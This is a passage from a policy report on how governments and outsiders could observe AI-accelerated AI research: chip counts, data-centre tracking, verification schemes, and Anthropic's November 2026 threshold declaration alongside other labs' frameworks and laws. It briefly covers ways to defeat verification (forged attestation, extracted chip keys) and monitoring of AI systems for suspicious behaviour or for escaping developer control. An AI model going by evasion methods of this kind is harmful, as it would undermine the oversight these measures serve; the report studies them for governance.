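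On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. Many of the missing chips are probably in sites below 100 MW. Others may be in buildings similar to Amazon's standard data centre, which has no obvious external fans and can hold tens of thousands of chips.

Trackers also disagree about sites they can all see. According to Data Center Richness' *Data Centers 2026*, Epoch AI expected Amazon's site in New Carlisle, Indiana, to be the first to reach 1 GW, while the research firm SemiAnalysis ranked it fourth. SemiAnalysis sells its model privately, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out, so outsiders can't easily tell why the forecasts differ.

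Observers can spot a data centre long before it opens, because construction takes from just over a year to about 3.6 years, according to GlobeSt's *A new map tracks the race to build massive AI data centers* (2026), and free satellite images are sharp enough to show cleared land and new roofs. It is harder to tell when a building starts running, because counting its cooling fans requires sharper, paid images. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* covers a campus in Inner Mongolia where one building did not seem to be fully running on March 5, 2026, but was running on May 12, so its start date is uncertain by about ten weeks. The newest satellite image in the entry's November 6 update was from August 20, eleven weeks earlier.

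### Counting chips from sales

Analysts can also estimate the stock of chips without locating data centres, by dividing chipmakers' revenue by chip prices. NVIDIA reported $111 billion of revenue from AI computing products between February and October 2025. Epoch AI uses NVIDIA's disclosures to investors to split such totals among chip models, then divides each model's revenue by its estimated price. It estimates that a GB200 sells for between $33,000 and $42,000, so if NVIDIA earned $40 billion from that chip, it sold between 950,000 and 1.2 million.

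NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, provided a rare check on this method when he disclosed that the company had shipped three million Blackwell chips by October 2025, excluding China. Epoch AI's model gave 2.54 million. An error of 15 per cent is good for an outside estimate, but NVIDIA's sales are the easiest to estimate. Across all chipmakers, most of the 90 per cent intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* have an upper bound about twice the lower bound, and the estimates for Amazon's chips are the least certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the total sold worldwide at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026.

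Revenue figures come out some weeks after a quarter ends. But a chip takes six weeks to six months to go from sale to use, so analysts can sometimes count chips before anyone switches them on.

A chip count can still understate the growth that matters to a software feedback loop. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A state that measured only raw computing capacity would have underestimated, by a factor of about 1.8, how much the world's capacity to run automated researchers had grown.

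### Whose chips are they?

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so the owner of a data centre is often not the company using it. To estimate what OpenAI uses, Epoch AI starts with the company's disclosure of 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. That converts to 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gives 1.64 million, which supports the estimate. The evidence on Anthropic is weaker because the main figure, 1.4 GW, comes from a memo in which OpenAI described its competitor to investors.

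Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute (yet)* estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025, and that the five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half. Watching only those five would miss a lot of capacity that another developer could rent.

Tenants can also change quickly. Willison (2026) quotes a filing in which SpaceX reports renting part of its Colossus data centres to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month, under a deal that either side can end on 90 days' notice. SpaceX was training its own Grok 5 model at one of those sites. If the deal ended, a large stock of chips could pass from one frontier developer to another without any change visible by satellite.

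### Experiments, training and customers

A laboratory uses its computing power to run experiments, to carry out the final training runs that produce its released models, and to serve customers. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares OpenAI with two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, whose stock market listings revealed their research costs. The table adds spending on serving customers where a figure exists. The Anthropic figures are Epoch AI's, based on reporting by The Information, and the OpenAI figures for 2025 come from Ars Technica's *Leaked financial docs show OpenAI is losing billions of dollars a year*.

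| Company and period | Research computing | Serving customers | Final runs as a share of research computing |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | Up to $2.65 billion | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | $10.6 billion, paid to Microsoft | Up to $7.5 billion | Unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | Unknown |
| MiniMax, late 2024 to late 2025 | $141 million | Not compared | 22.6% |
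| Z.ai, mid-2024 to mid-2025 | $216 million | Not compared | 12.3% |

The OpenAI figures for customers are upper limits because they include costs other than computing, and the 2025 research figure leaves out spending with other cloud companies. Still, both OpenAI and Anthropic seem to have spent around 60 per cent of their computing budgets on research in 2025. If Anthropic used a tenth of its research computing for final training runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, then 54 per cent of its total went to experiments and other research, 6 per cent to final training and 40 per cent to customers.

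The split may have changed since. Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026 (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*) and nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third (Epoch AI, *The finances of AI*). The third-quarter figure exceeds the total for all of 2025, but neither figure shows how much went to research.

Changing the split is easy. Anthropic built software that assigns work to different chips and clouds. Podcast Digest's *Inside Anthropic's $100 Billion AI Compute Commitment* summarises an interview in which its finance chief, Krishna Rao, described computing power as interchangeable between developing models, speeding up the company's own work and serving customers. If Anthropic cut the customers' share from 40 to 20 per cent, its research computing would grow by a third without any new chips. By Greenblatt's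 formula, research would then go about 14 per cent faster, even if labour stayed the same.

A shift of chips from serving customers to AI research could be an early sign of a software loop. A company gives up revenue when it takes chips away from paying customers, so it must expect the research to be worth more. Heat measurements would probably not reveal the shift, because the same chips in the same building would give off about as much heat as before. Customers might notice tighter usage limits or higher prices, but a surge in demand has the same effect.

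An electricity meter might reveal slightly more than a satellite. Customers' use rises and falls over the day, while research jobs can run all night, so a flatter daily curve could mean more research. It could also mean that the company had started selling cheap overnight processing. The company's scheduling records would settle the question within a day, but Anthropic dropped METR's planned check of a related split, between capabilities and safety.

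### Why training-run thresholds miss the loop

Several laws impose extra duties on developers based on the computation used to train a single model. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26. These thresholds are simple to apply and cover the largest models, but a software loop can run mostly on computations too small to reach them.

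Suppose a laboratory devotes 500,000 H100-equivalents to experiments, which is less than a third of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. If the chips run at 20 per cent of their peak speed, they perform about 1.5 × 10^27 operations in 90 days, or 15 times California's threshold. But if the laboratory divides the work into 1,500 experiments of 10^24 operations each, every experiment is only a hundredth of the threshold, so none of them counts. The laboratory would cross the threshold when it used the results to train its next large model, but most of the research would be over by then.

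An AI agent that reads papers, proposes an experiment and writes the code uses an existing model, so its computation doesn't count towards the training of a new one. A limit on the total computing a company uses for research each quarter would cover both these agents and small experiments, but it would rely on the company to report honestly which work is research.

### Where the chips are

A location check uses the speed of light to limit how far a chip can be from a trusted server. The server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and returns. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 20 milliseconds, the chip can be at most 2,000 kilometres away. Singapore is about 2,600 kilometres from Shenzhen, so an answer that fast to a server in Singapore would rule out Shenzhen. The operator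 can delay an answer to make a chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

In December 2025, Reuters reported that NVIDIA had built location-checking software that customers could choose to install, starting with Blackwell chips. Smugglers would not choose to install it, so the check would have to be compulsory for every exported chip and treat a failure to respond as a warning. Even then, someone who extracted a chip's key could have another machine respond from the approved location. Chips sold before the requirement took effect would not be covered.

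Smuggling is a useful test of how well governments track chips now. In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. The width of that range is evidence of how little anyone knew. In December 2025 the US Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of NVIDIA chips. At about $28,000 each, $160 million worth is fewer than 6,000 chips. On December 3, 2026, Huang told a Senate hearing that he now believed people were smuggling computers with NVIDIA's chips, PBS News reported.

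The central estimate is about 1 per cent of the 15 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. This is far less than the error in the total, so a global count could not reveal the loss. But the chips would matter a lot to whoever received them. If they were all H100s, they would provide more computing power than the whole Horinger campus.

### Reports from operators

A company can use chips located in another country without smuggling them. Chinese laboratories have rented NVIDIA chips in overseas data centres, and a US rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, is meant to control this by requiring licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times reported in November that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it could no longer rent chips overseas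 at all.

The rule is a hard test because it depends on operators knowing their customers. A cloud company has good records of how many chips an account uses and for how long, but it may not know who ultimately controls the account. A customer can also spread its work over several shell companies and clouds, so that no operator sees a significant amount. In early December the rule was barely two weeks old, too new to have a record of enforcement.

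The rule also collects the wrong information for observing a software loop, because it is designed to identify customers. A similar system could require operators to report each large customer's total use every month. That would work fairly well for a laboratory that rents computing power, but less well for Google, Meta and SpaceX, which own their data centres and would be reporting on themselves.

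### What the chips are doing

An operator can roughly tell training from other work by measuring network traffic, without reading its contents. Chips that train one large model together exchange huge amounts of data, while copies of a finished model can each serve customers almost independently. But small experiments fit on a few machines, so in aggregate their traffic may look much like that of models serving customers.

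Stronger methods check the computation itself. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips save occasional fingerprints of the model they are training. The developer later hands over a record of the run, and an inspector repeats randomly chosen pieces to see whether they produce the same fingerprints. The inspector doesn't need to repeat much. If a share f of the work was not what the developer declared, the chance that n random checks find at least one false piece is

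1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 per cent of the work is falsely declared, 60 checks have a 95 per cent chance of finding some of it. If only 1 per cent is falsely declared, it takes 300 checks to have the same chance.

Researchers have tried parts of this on small models, but it is still a prototype. Chips can give slightly different results when they repeat a calculation, so inspectors need to allow a tolerance, and a cheat could try to hide within it. Companies also don't want inspectors to see their methods. Recent NVIDIA chips support confidential computing, which lets a chip certify what software it is running without exposing the data. In 2025, however, academic researchers showed that an attacker with physical access to a server, which a data centre's owner always has, could forge these certificates using less than $1,000 of equipment.

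Even perfect verification of which model a laboratory is running would not show how much of its work is automated research. Suppose a laboratory runs 100,000 copies of its best model, half writing code for customers and half writing code for its next model. Both halves run the same program on the same kind of chip. An inspector could confirm that the laboratory was running the model it had declared and still be unable to tell which copies were working on the next model. To find out, the inspector would have to see where the requests came from, or read some of them.

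One proposal is to combine these methods in a single pilot data centre designed to be fully verifiable. Inspectors could record every chip on arrival, seal the machines, monitor the cables in and out, and check samples of the work. The pilot could be small. At Epoch AI's average of $38 billion per gigawatt, 1 MW costs about $38 million and holds some 480 GB200s, though a small site would cost more per chip and the monitoring would be extra. Nobody knows how often a skilled operator would succeed in cheating or how much the checks would slow ordinary work. The pilot could measure both, and it would be worth hiring a team to try to cheat. The pilot could not reveal a second, undeclared data centre, which would still take satellites, sales records and informants to find.

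### Watching a rival

Foreign programmes are harder to observe because a state can't require reports from them, but outsiders can still learn a lot, as Horinger shows. Epoch AI's analysts used water vapour above the cooling towers, parked cars, and coloured smears left in the images by moving fan blades to judge that its buildings were running. A local government notice helped them work out when another building was completed. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* puts the campus at 170 MW and 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest site, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

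That estimate assumes the campus uses Huawei's own chips, which do about half as much computation per megawatt as the NVIDIA mix in OpenAI's data centres. If the buildings held that mix instead, the same heat would correspond to about 160,000 H100-equivalents. A satellite also can't show what the chips are used for. At 20 per cent of peak speed, the Horinger campus could run about 250 experiments of 10^24 operations in 90 days, or its chips could be used over the same period to answer queries from Huawei's customers.

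Hardware evidence is better at showing what a rival can't do. Chinese chipmakers are short of high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply in 2028, Huawei's output would be only about 11 per cent of NVIDIA's. An American official could therefore be fairly confident that China would not overtake the United States in computing power unnoticed, but much less confident about Chinese algorithms.

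Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines a leaked transcript in which Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, discussed the lab's computing infrastructure and how it trains and runs models. A rival can learn more about research from one such conversation than from years of satellite images. But leaks come at random, and the speaker may be mistaken or boasting.

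*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a form of deterrence that depends on rival states being able to observe each other's AI projects. They argue that if one state sought runaway progress through automated research, others would see a threat to their survival and sabotage the project, first with cyberattacks and then, if those failed, with strikes on data centres. The expectation of sabotage should deter every state from trying. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think that spies could learn of such a project because laboratories are poorly secured, and that data centres are too large to hide or easily defend.

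The second claim fits the evidence much better than the first. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold objects that chips and buildings are poor proxies for progress, so a state could miss a real breakthrough or attack over an imaginary one. The nuclear comparison is weak here because a missile launch is obvious, while a software loop could begin in a data centre that has been running for two years.

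False alarms are a serious danger even with a good detector. Suppose a state's detector never missed a real bid but had the 38 per cent false-alarm rate of Ho and colleagues' program. If one rival in twenty were making a bid, about seven in eight alarms would be false.

Spies would detect more than a public index, and Hendrycks and his co-authors could reply that deterrence needs only a fair chance of being caught. A state that expects to be caught four times in five may well hold back. But that reply addresses only the problem of bids that go undetected. A state that is not racing could still be attacked by mistake, and it can't disprove a suspicion about its software by showing rivals its buildings. It would have its own reason to want a working method of verification, since letting rivals check may be safer than leaving them to guess.

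## Company thresholds: how Anthropic's trigger was reached

An AI laboratory can track how fast its own research is moving, but it has to decide how fast is too fast. Several AI companies have tried to settle this in advance by writing thresholds into their safety policies. These are levels of capability or acceleration at which the company plans to take certain precautions. Setting them early should shorten the response time, because the company won't have to debate what counts as a warning after the research has already sped up.

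In November 2026 Anthropic declared that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research. The declaration came after nine months of risk reports, outside reviews and changes of wording.

### What the policy requires

The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8 gives two ways to meet the threshold. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The other is "dramatic acceleration", which requires Anthropic to "observe or expect double the rate of progress" in overall capabilities. Automated research, and not just extra staff or chips, must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

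Doubling the rate of progress means making two normal years of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, training computation triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, which together are equivalent to nine times the computation. A year at double the rate would be equivalent to 9 × 9 = 81 times the computation. If computation still only tripled, algorithms would have to become 27 times as efficient, which would normally take three years.

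So doubling researchers' productivity would fall well short of the threshold. The February version of the policy did not make clear whether "doubling" referred to researchers' output or to the progress of the models. Anthropic (2026) clarified this in April, after readers noticed the ambiguity.

### From February to November

On February 10, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold at the time, the ability to fully automate entry-level AI research. It admitted that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it liked. It replaced the whole policy two weeks later.

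Anthropic argued in its February risk report that Opus 4.6 and its weaker models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR criticised the evidence in May and said that, on that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. Later evidence persuaded it, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a field. The absence of such reports is reasonable evidence about a model that has been on sale for three months, but it doesn't help assess a model that only employees can use.

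The next report came out on August 14 and described the models Anthropic had on July 15. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) noted that one of them was an unreleased model more capable than Claude Mythos 5. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a significant speed-up from AI but estimated it at less than a factor of two.

METR also read the private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought it was more likely too high than too low, but still wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

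METR was right that nobody can measure the pace of AI progress well enough to tell 1.97 from 2. Its later estimate, based on Anthropic's capability index, had a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Someone who read only the public report would have thought Anthropic was just below the threshold, while someone who read the private one would have thought it was at the threshold.

Anthropic was also fairly confident that factors other than AI had produced the speed-up of 2025, although AI had become a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes this assessment from the August report. The threshold requires AI to be a substantial cause, so a company could accept a figure of two and still conclude that it had not crossed the threshold.

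On November 5 METR published its review of the August report. METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It did not say this was likely. According to Zinner, most of the researchers involved at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models had not crossed it by then.

The next day Cotra, who took no part in METR's investigation, went further, concluding that two findings from METR's wider assessment already met the policy's test: Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, and AI was probably the main reason the faster pace was continuing. The disagreement is partly about dates, since METR's review concerned July and its wider assessment ran to October.

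Meanwhile, Anthropic was revising the risk warnings in its securities filing. Zinner compares three versions. On October 26 the company warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it announced that it had met the threshold. It said it based this decision on its expectations for future models and its general pace of progress, not on anything it had observed in current models.

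One day earlier, Anthropic had judged in its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, with some uncertainty, that this model did not meet the threshold. As Zinner points out, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other about where the research is heading. But Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page, so anyone who followed Anthropic's safety policy without reading its share prospectus could have missed the most important decision yet made under that policy.

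### Acting on a forecast

A good reason to let expectations count is that benchmark scores describe finished models, so they reflect research that people and AI systems did months earlier. Even someone with perfect access to Anthropic's index would have needed about three months to notice that the pace had doubled, and longer to rule out a one-time jump. A company that acts on a forecast can avoid this delay, and might act before the acceleration begins.

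The public can't check the forecast. METR lists forecasts for future models among the evidence Anthropic redacted, and the filing does not identify the models, the expected acceleration or the date. If no doubling appears, Anthropic can say that one is still coming. A company that wanted to avoid reaching its own threshold could also forecast a smaller acceleration.

A dated prediction would solve much of this. The illustrative rates used earlier for Anthropic's index were 15.5 points a year before the acceleration and 28.8 after it. Over the next six months, the best internal model would gain about 8 points at the slower rate and 14 at the faster one. The gap of more than 6 points is nearly twice the assumed measurement error of 3.4, so an evaluator could tell in May which forecast had been closer. If publishing the prediction would help competitors, Anthropic could give it to METR confidentially.

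### Twice as fast as what?

Anthropic has changed the baseline as well as the wording. Its 2025 policy compared progress with the average from 2018 to early 2024, when the company roughly estimated that the effective computation behind the best models grew 35-fold a year. Doubling that rate would fit two years of growth into one, an increase of more than a thousandfold. The 9-fold and 81-fold figures in the current policy are only an illustration, but they show how much the required progress depends on the rate the company considers normal.

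The current baseline is either the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI or the fastest rate it has sustained without such help over at least three generations of models, whichever is faster. Using the fastest period guards against false alarms, because a company recovering from a slow year will look as if it is accelerating. But it also makes the threshold harder to reach. If the best earlier stretch had been 20 index points a year, for example, the recent trend would be far short of a doubling.

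Under the July revision, AI that only offsets a slowdown in progress doesn't count as dramatic acceleration. Suppose good ideas become so hard to find that progress without AI would fall to half its old speed, and AI brings it back to normal. AI has doubled the pace compared with what it would have been, but the models are improving no faster than before. Anthropic reasons that if the growing difficulty keeps cancelling out the help from AI, there is no particular reason to expect progress to speed up sharply.

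That is a fair argument about an explosion, but a company in this position would depend on AI for half of its progress without reaching its threshold. If ideas then stopped getting harder to find, progress could accelerate suddenly. A lower threshold for dependence on AI, with lighter requirements, would be sensible. Anthropic acknowledges that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be worth adding, and that the existing one "has proven difficult to operationalize".

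The revision took effect a week before the date covered by the August report. The timing is awkward, though the new wording did not help Anthropic avoid the threshold for long, since the company declared it met four months later. A stronger complaint is that the policy went through five versions between February and July, three of which changed this threshold. An outside evaluator comparing the February and August reports would first have to work out how much of the difference came from the changed definition.

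### Who decides, and how often

Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of the policy, make the final decision on each risk report, then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the Trust as a body of trustees who have no financial stake in the company and can choose a majority of its directors. The board and the Trust have to approve a report only if Anthropic is relying heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk its competitors create anyway.

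The Trust can also demand an outside review. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that the Trust did not demand one for the August report, and thinks it should next time. METR reviewed the report anyway, but on terms that Anthropic agreed to. When METR reviewed a different section of the report, on the danger that AI systems act against their developers' wishes, Anthropic could veto publication or redact any of METR's text. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that no conclusions changed. They expect different terms in future.

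The full external review set out in the policy would be more independent. The reviewing organisation must not have a financial interest in Anthropic, the Trust must approve the choice, and the reviewers can publish anything that isn't confidential, including criticism of how the company treated them.

Risk reports appear every three to six months and describe the company as it was up to 30 days before publication. If AI doubled the pace of progress the day after the date a report covers, that report would not include the change. The next report might come out six months later, so the public could wait seven months to learn of it. In that time, Anthropic would make as much progress as it would have made in fourteen months at the old rate. The policy calls for outside reviewers to comment within another 30 days, but METR's review of the August section on automated research came out 83 days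 after the report, as part of a much larger investigation.

Anthropic must also publish an extra analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly. This could shorten the delay a lot. But the 30 days start only when the company itself makes that determination, and for the November threshold, making the determination was the slow step.

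### What changed after November 10

Anthropic has five main plans for a company at this threshold:

- run ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the best-funded attackers
- keep logs of all critical AI development and have AI search them for security threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems
- examine its models systematically for dangerous tendencies
- become better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all the participants in its bug bounty programs combined
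- publish its progress on all of this, with a review by at least one outside party

Anthropic had launched the security projects by April, long before the declaration. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, the company reached its goal for finding ways around its safeguards on October 6, five weeks before the filing. It did so with an automated system that it compared with bug bounties on its biological weapons safeguards. The logs may prove the most useful measure for observing the loop, because a complete record of AI development would also show how much of the work AI was doing.

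None of the five plans slows the research down. After the declaration, Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold and would report more later.

The policy's firmer duties depend on whether a model is "highly capable", meaning that Anthropic has concluded that the model itself crosses the threshold. A full external review is compulsory if a risk report covers such a model and has redactions that prevent readers from judging its conclusions. Anthropic declared the threshold met because of models it expects to have, but judged that its newest released model had not met it. Read literally, the declaration therefore didn't make this review compulsory for any model the company had released.

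Anthropic promises to delay development in two situations. In the first, it has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It would then wait until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer had a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, and it would wait until it matched them. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless competitor, when a delay might matter most. Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" pausing in cases outside the policy's list.

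### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Forethought

OpenAI set two levels for AI self-improvement in the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*. A model reaches "High" if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. "Critical" requires either a research agent better than any human scientist or a pace, sustained for several months, at which the company produces a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024.

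Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 also has two levels. The company reaches one when it has used AI to accelerate AI development and progress has become substantially faster than its historical rate. It reaches the other when AI can do all the work of any Google team working to improve AI, at a similar cost.

The research organisation Forethought published a stricter proposal in a rough research note, *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025). The note treats AI that could triple the 2020–2023 pace of software progress as extremely dangerous. It sets two warning signs below that level, and a laboratory that saw either would have to pause unless it already had strong protections.

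| Threshold | What reaches it | Last known status |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Overall progress doubles, or is expected to, or AI could replace all research staff | Declared met in November 2026, on expected progress |
| OpenAI, High | AI is worth a mid-career engineer for every researcher | GPT-5 judged below it in August 2025 |
| OpenAI, Critical | Superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace for several months | GPT-5 was below High |
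| Google, acceleration | AI has made progress substantially faster | Not reached by Gemini 4 Argon |
| Google, automation | AI can do all the work of any team improving AI | Not reached by Gemini 4 Argon |
| Forethought, warning signs | Three years of software progress in 18 months, or AI doing many research tasks alone | A proposal |

FutureSearch, which produces forecasts with AI, reports Google's status from the model card for Gemini 4 Argon and estimates a roughly 30 per cent chance of a reported threshold crossing by late 2027. Google hasn't defined "substantially", so it has a lot of discretion in deciding when it has crossed the threshold.

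OpenAI's judgement of GPT-5 is too old to show where its present models stand. The automated "research intern" that OpenAI announced in September 2026 sounds close to the assistant described in its definition of High. Critical is much further away, and the part of its definition that concerns pace would be met late. If "several months" means three, a laboratory working at five times its old speed would make fifteen months of progress, measured at the old speed, before it met the test. But OpenAI's framework sets a firmer consequence than Anthropic's. Under the 2025 version, OpenAI would halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards for the Critical level.

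Forethought's thresholds are no higher than Anthropic's. Its numbers look higher because it counts only software progress, while Anthropic counts all progress, including what comes from more chips. In Anthropic's example, software efficiency and computation each grow threefold in a normal year, for a 9-fold gain overall. If software progressed three times as fast, efficiency would grow 27-fold and the overall gain would be 81-fold, equal to two normal years, which is Anthropic's doubling. If software progressed twice as fast, the overall gain would be 27-fold, or one and a half normal years. Forethought would therefore warn at 1.5 on Anthropic's scale, and it regards 2 as the danger itself.

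Forethought's first warning sign is three years of software progress in eighteen months, plausibly because of AI. Suppose Anthropic's software progress tripled in speed in October 2025, the increase needed to double overall progress if software normally accounts for half of it. By July 2026, the previous eighteen months would include nine months at the old pace and nine at triple speed, equal to 36 months at the old pace, so Anthropic would have reached the threshold that month. Forethought wants laboratories to measure progress every two months, so a company following the proposal should have known by September.

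The other sign covers the case in which AI suddenly becomes much more useful, leaving no time between a twofold and a threefold speed-up. Companies would give each new model perhaps ten research tasks, chosen so that a model that failed half of them would be very unlikely to speed up research much. If a model passed, the company could let a few employees use it in a randomised trial before deciding whether to go on.

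The protections Forethought wants include security that could stop a well-resourced state from stealing the model, and monitoring good enough to prevent AI from corrupting the training of its successors. Anthropic's plans target similar dangers. But Anthropic's policy lacks two other protections Forethought wants: approval from a responsible outside organisation for any decision to improve capabilities rapidly, and a limit on how fast the company may advance.

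Forethought's rule calls for at least a temporary pause while a company finds out whether AI is responsible for a speed-up in its software progress. A company whose progress had sped up as much as Epoch AI's public index did in April 2024 might well have triggered the rule, even though AI was doing little of the research at the time. An unnecessary pause could be worth accepting if the investigation took weeks, but it would be much harder to accept if the investigation took as long as METR's did.

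### Can a company hold itself to a threshold?

One argument for voluntary thresholds is that insiders see the evidence first. Anthropic knew in August that it might already have doubled its pace, and outsiders learned this three months later from a reviewer the company had given access. The November decision also depended on forecasts that the public could not read, and METR saw forecasts of this kind only because Anthropic chose to share them. Another argument is that a company can rewrite a bad definition in weeks.

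Hiding a crossing would also be difficult. Anthropic must share each unredacted risk report with at least 200 of its employees, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. The company has also promised not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns publicly.

Anthropic had mixed incentives when it declared the threshold met, because it was preparing to sell shares. Investors may worry about a company that warns it could lose sight of its own research, or they may like one whose products are improving twice as fast. Leaving a known risk out of a securities filing can also lead to lawsuits, which may explain why the decision first appeared in one.

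Competition is a more serious problem than dishonesty. Anthropic's earlier policy committed it to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. The company dropped that commitment in February, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. OpenAI's 2025 framework similarly allows it to adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Each company's reasoning makes sense on its own, but if every company waits for the others, they can all cross their thresholds without any of them slowing down.

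Letting companies judge themselves makes this worse, because a company under pressure to keep going also chooses the baseline, the forecast and the wording. Mowshowitz expects laboratories to change thresholds that they cross without harm. Sometimes they would be right to, because a threshold can be set to trigger too early. But outsiders can't tell whether a company is correcting a bad threshold or removing an inconvenient one.

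Anthropic's threshold has so far been more useful for providing information than for slowing development. An outside evaluator could improve that information with little effort by keeping the baseline fixed and recording each forecast with its date. Slowing development is harder for one company to do alone. Anthropic suggests in its own policy that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which frontier developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are good enough.

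## Reporting laws and the 2026 proposals

No AI law requires a company to tell anyone that its research has sped up. Anthropic used a securities filing, a document meant to protect investors, to disclose that it had met its own threshold. California, New York and the European Union do regulate the developers of the largest models, and their rules partly cover models that only employees can use.

### What the laws require

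California's *SB 53* covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These large developers must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, including the risk from using their models internally. A catastrophic risk is roughly the risk that a single incident causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars of damage. Examples include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or one that escapes its developer's control.

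A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it makes of catastrophic risk from internal use. It must do so every three months by default, but the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes that a company can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The summaries are confidential and exempt from the state's public records law.

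New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and an amended version on March 27, 2026. The amended act follows SB 53 closely but gives companies less time to report incidents. Illinois passed its own frontier safety law in 2026.

The EU's AI Act sets a lower threshold of 10^25 operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which provides more detail. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that the EU requires disclosures directly to regulators, whereas California relies more on publication.

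| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | 10^26 operations, with most duties above $500 million in revenue | Same | 10^25 operations |
| Content on internal models | Risk framework and summaries of risk assessments | Follows SB 53 | Risk assessment, mainly for models going on the market |
| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office |
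| Regular deadline | Three months, or another reasonable schedule | Follows SB 53 | Two weeks to notify, full model report by release |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
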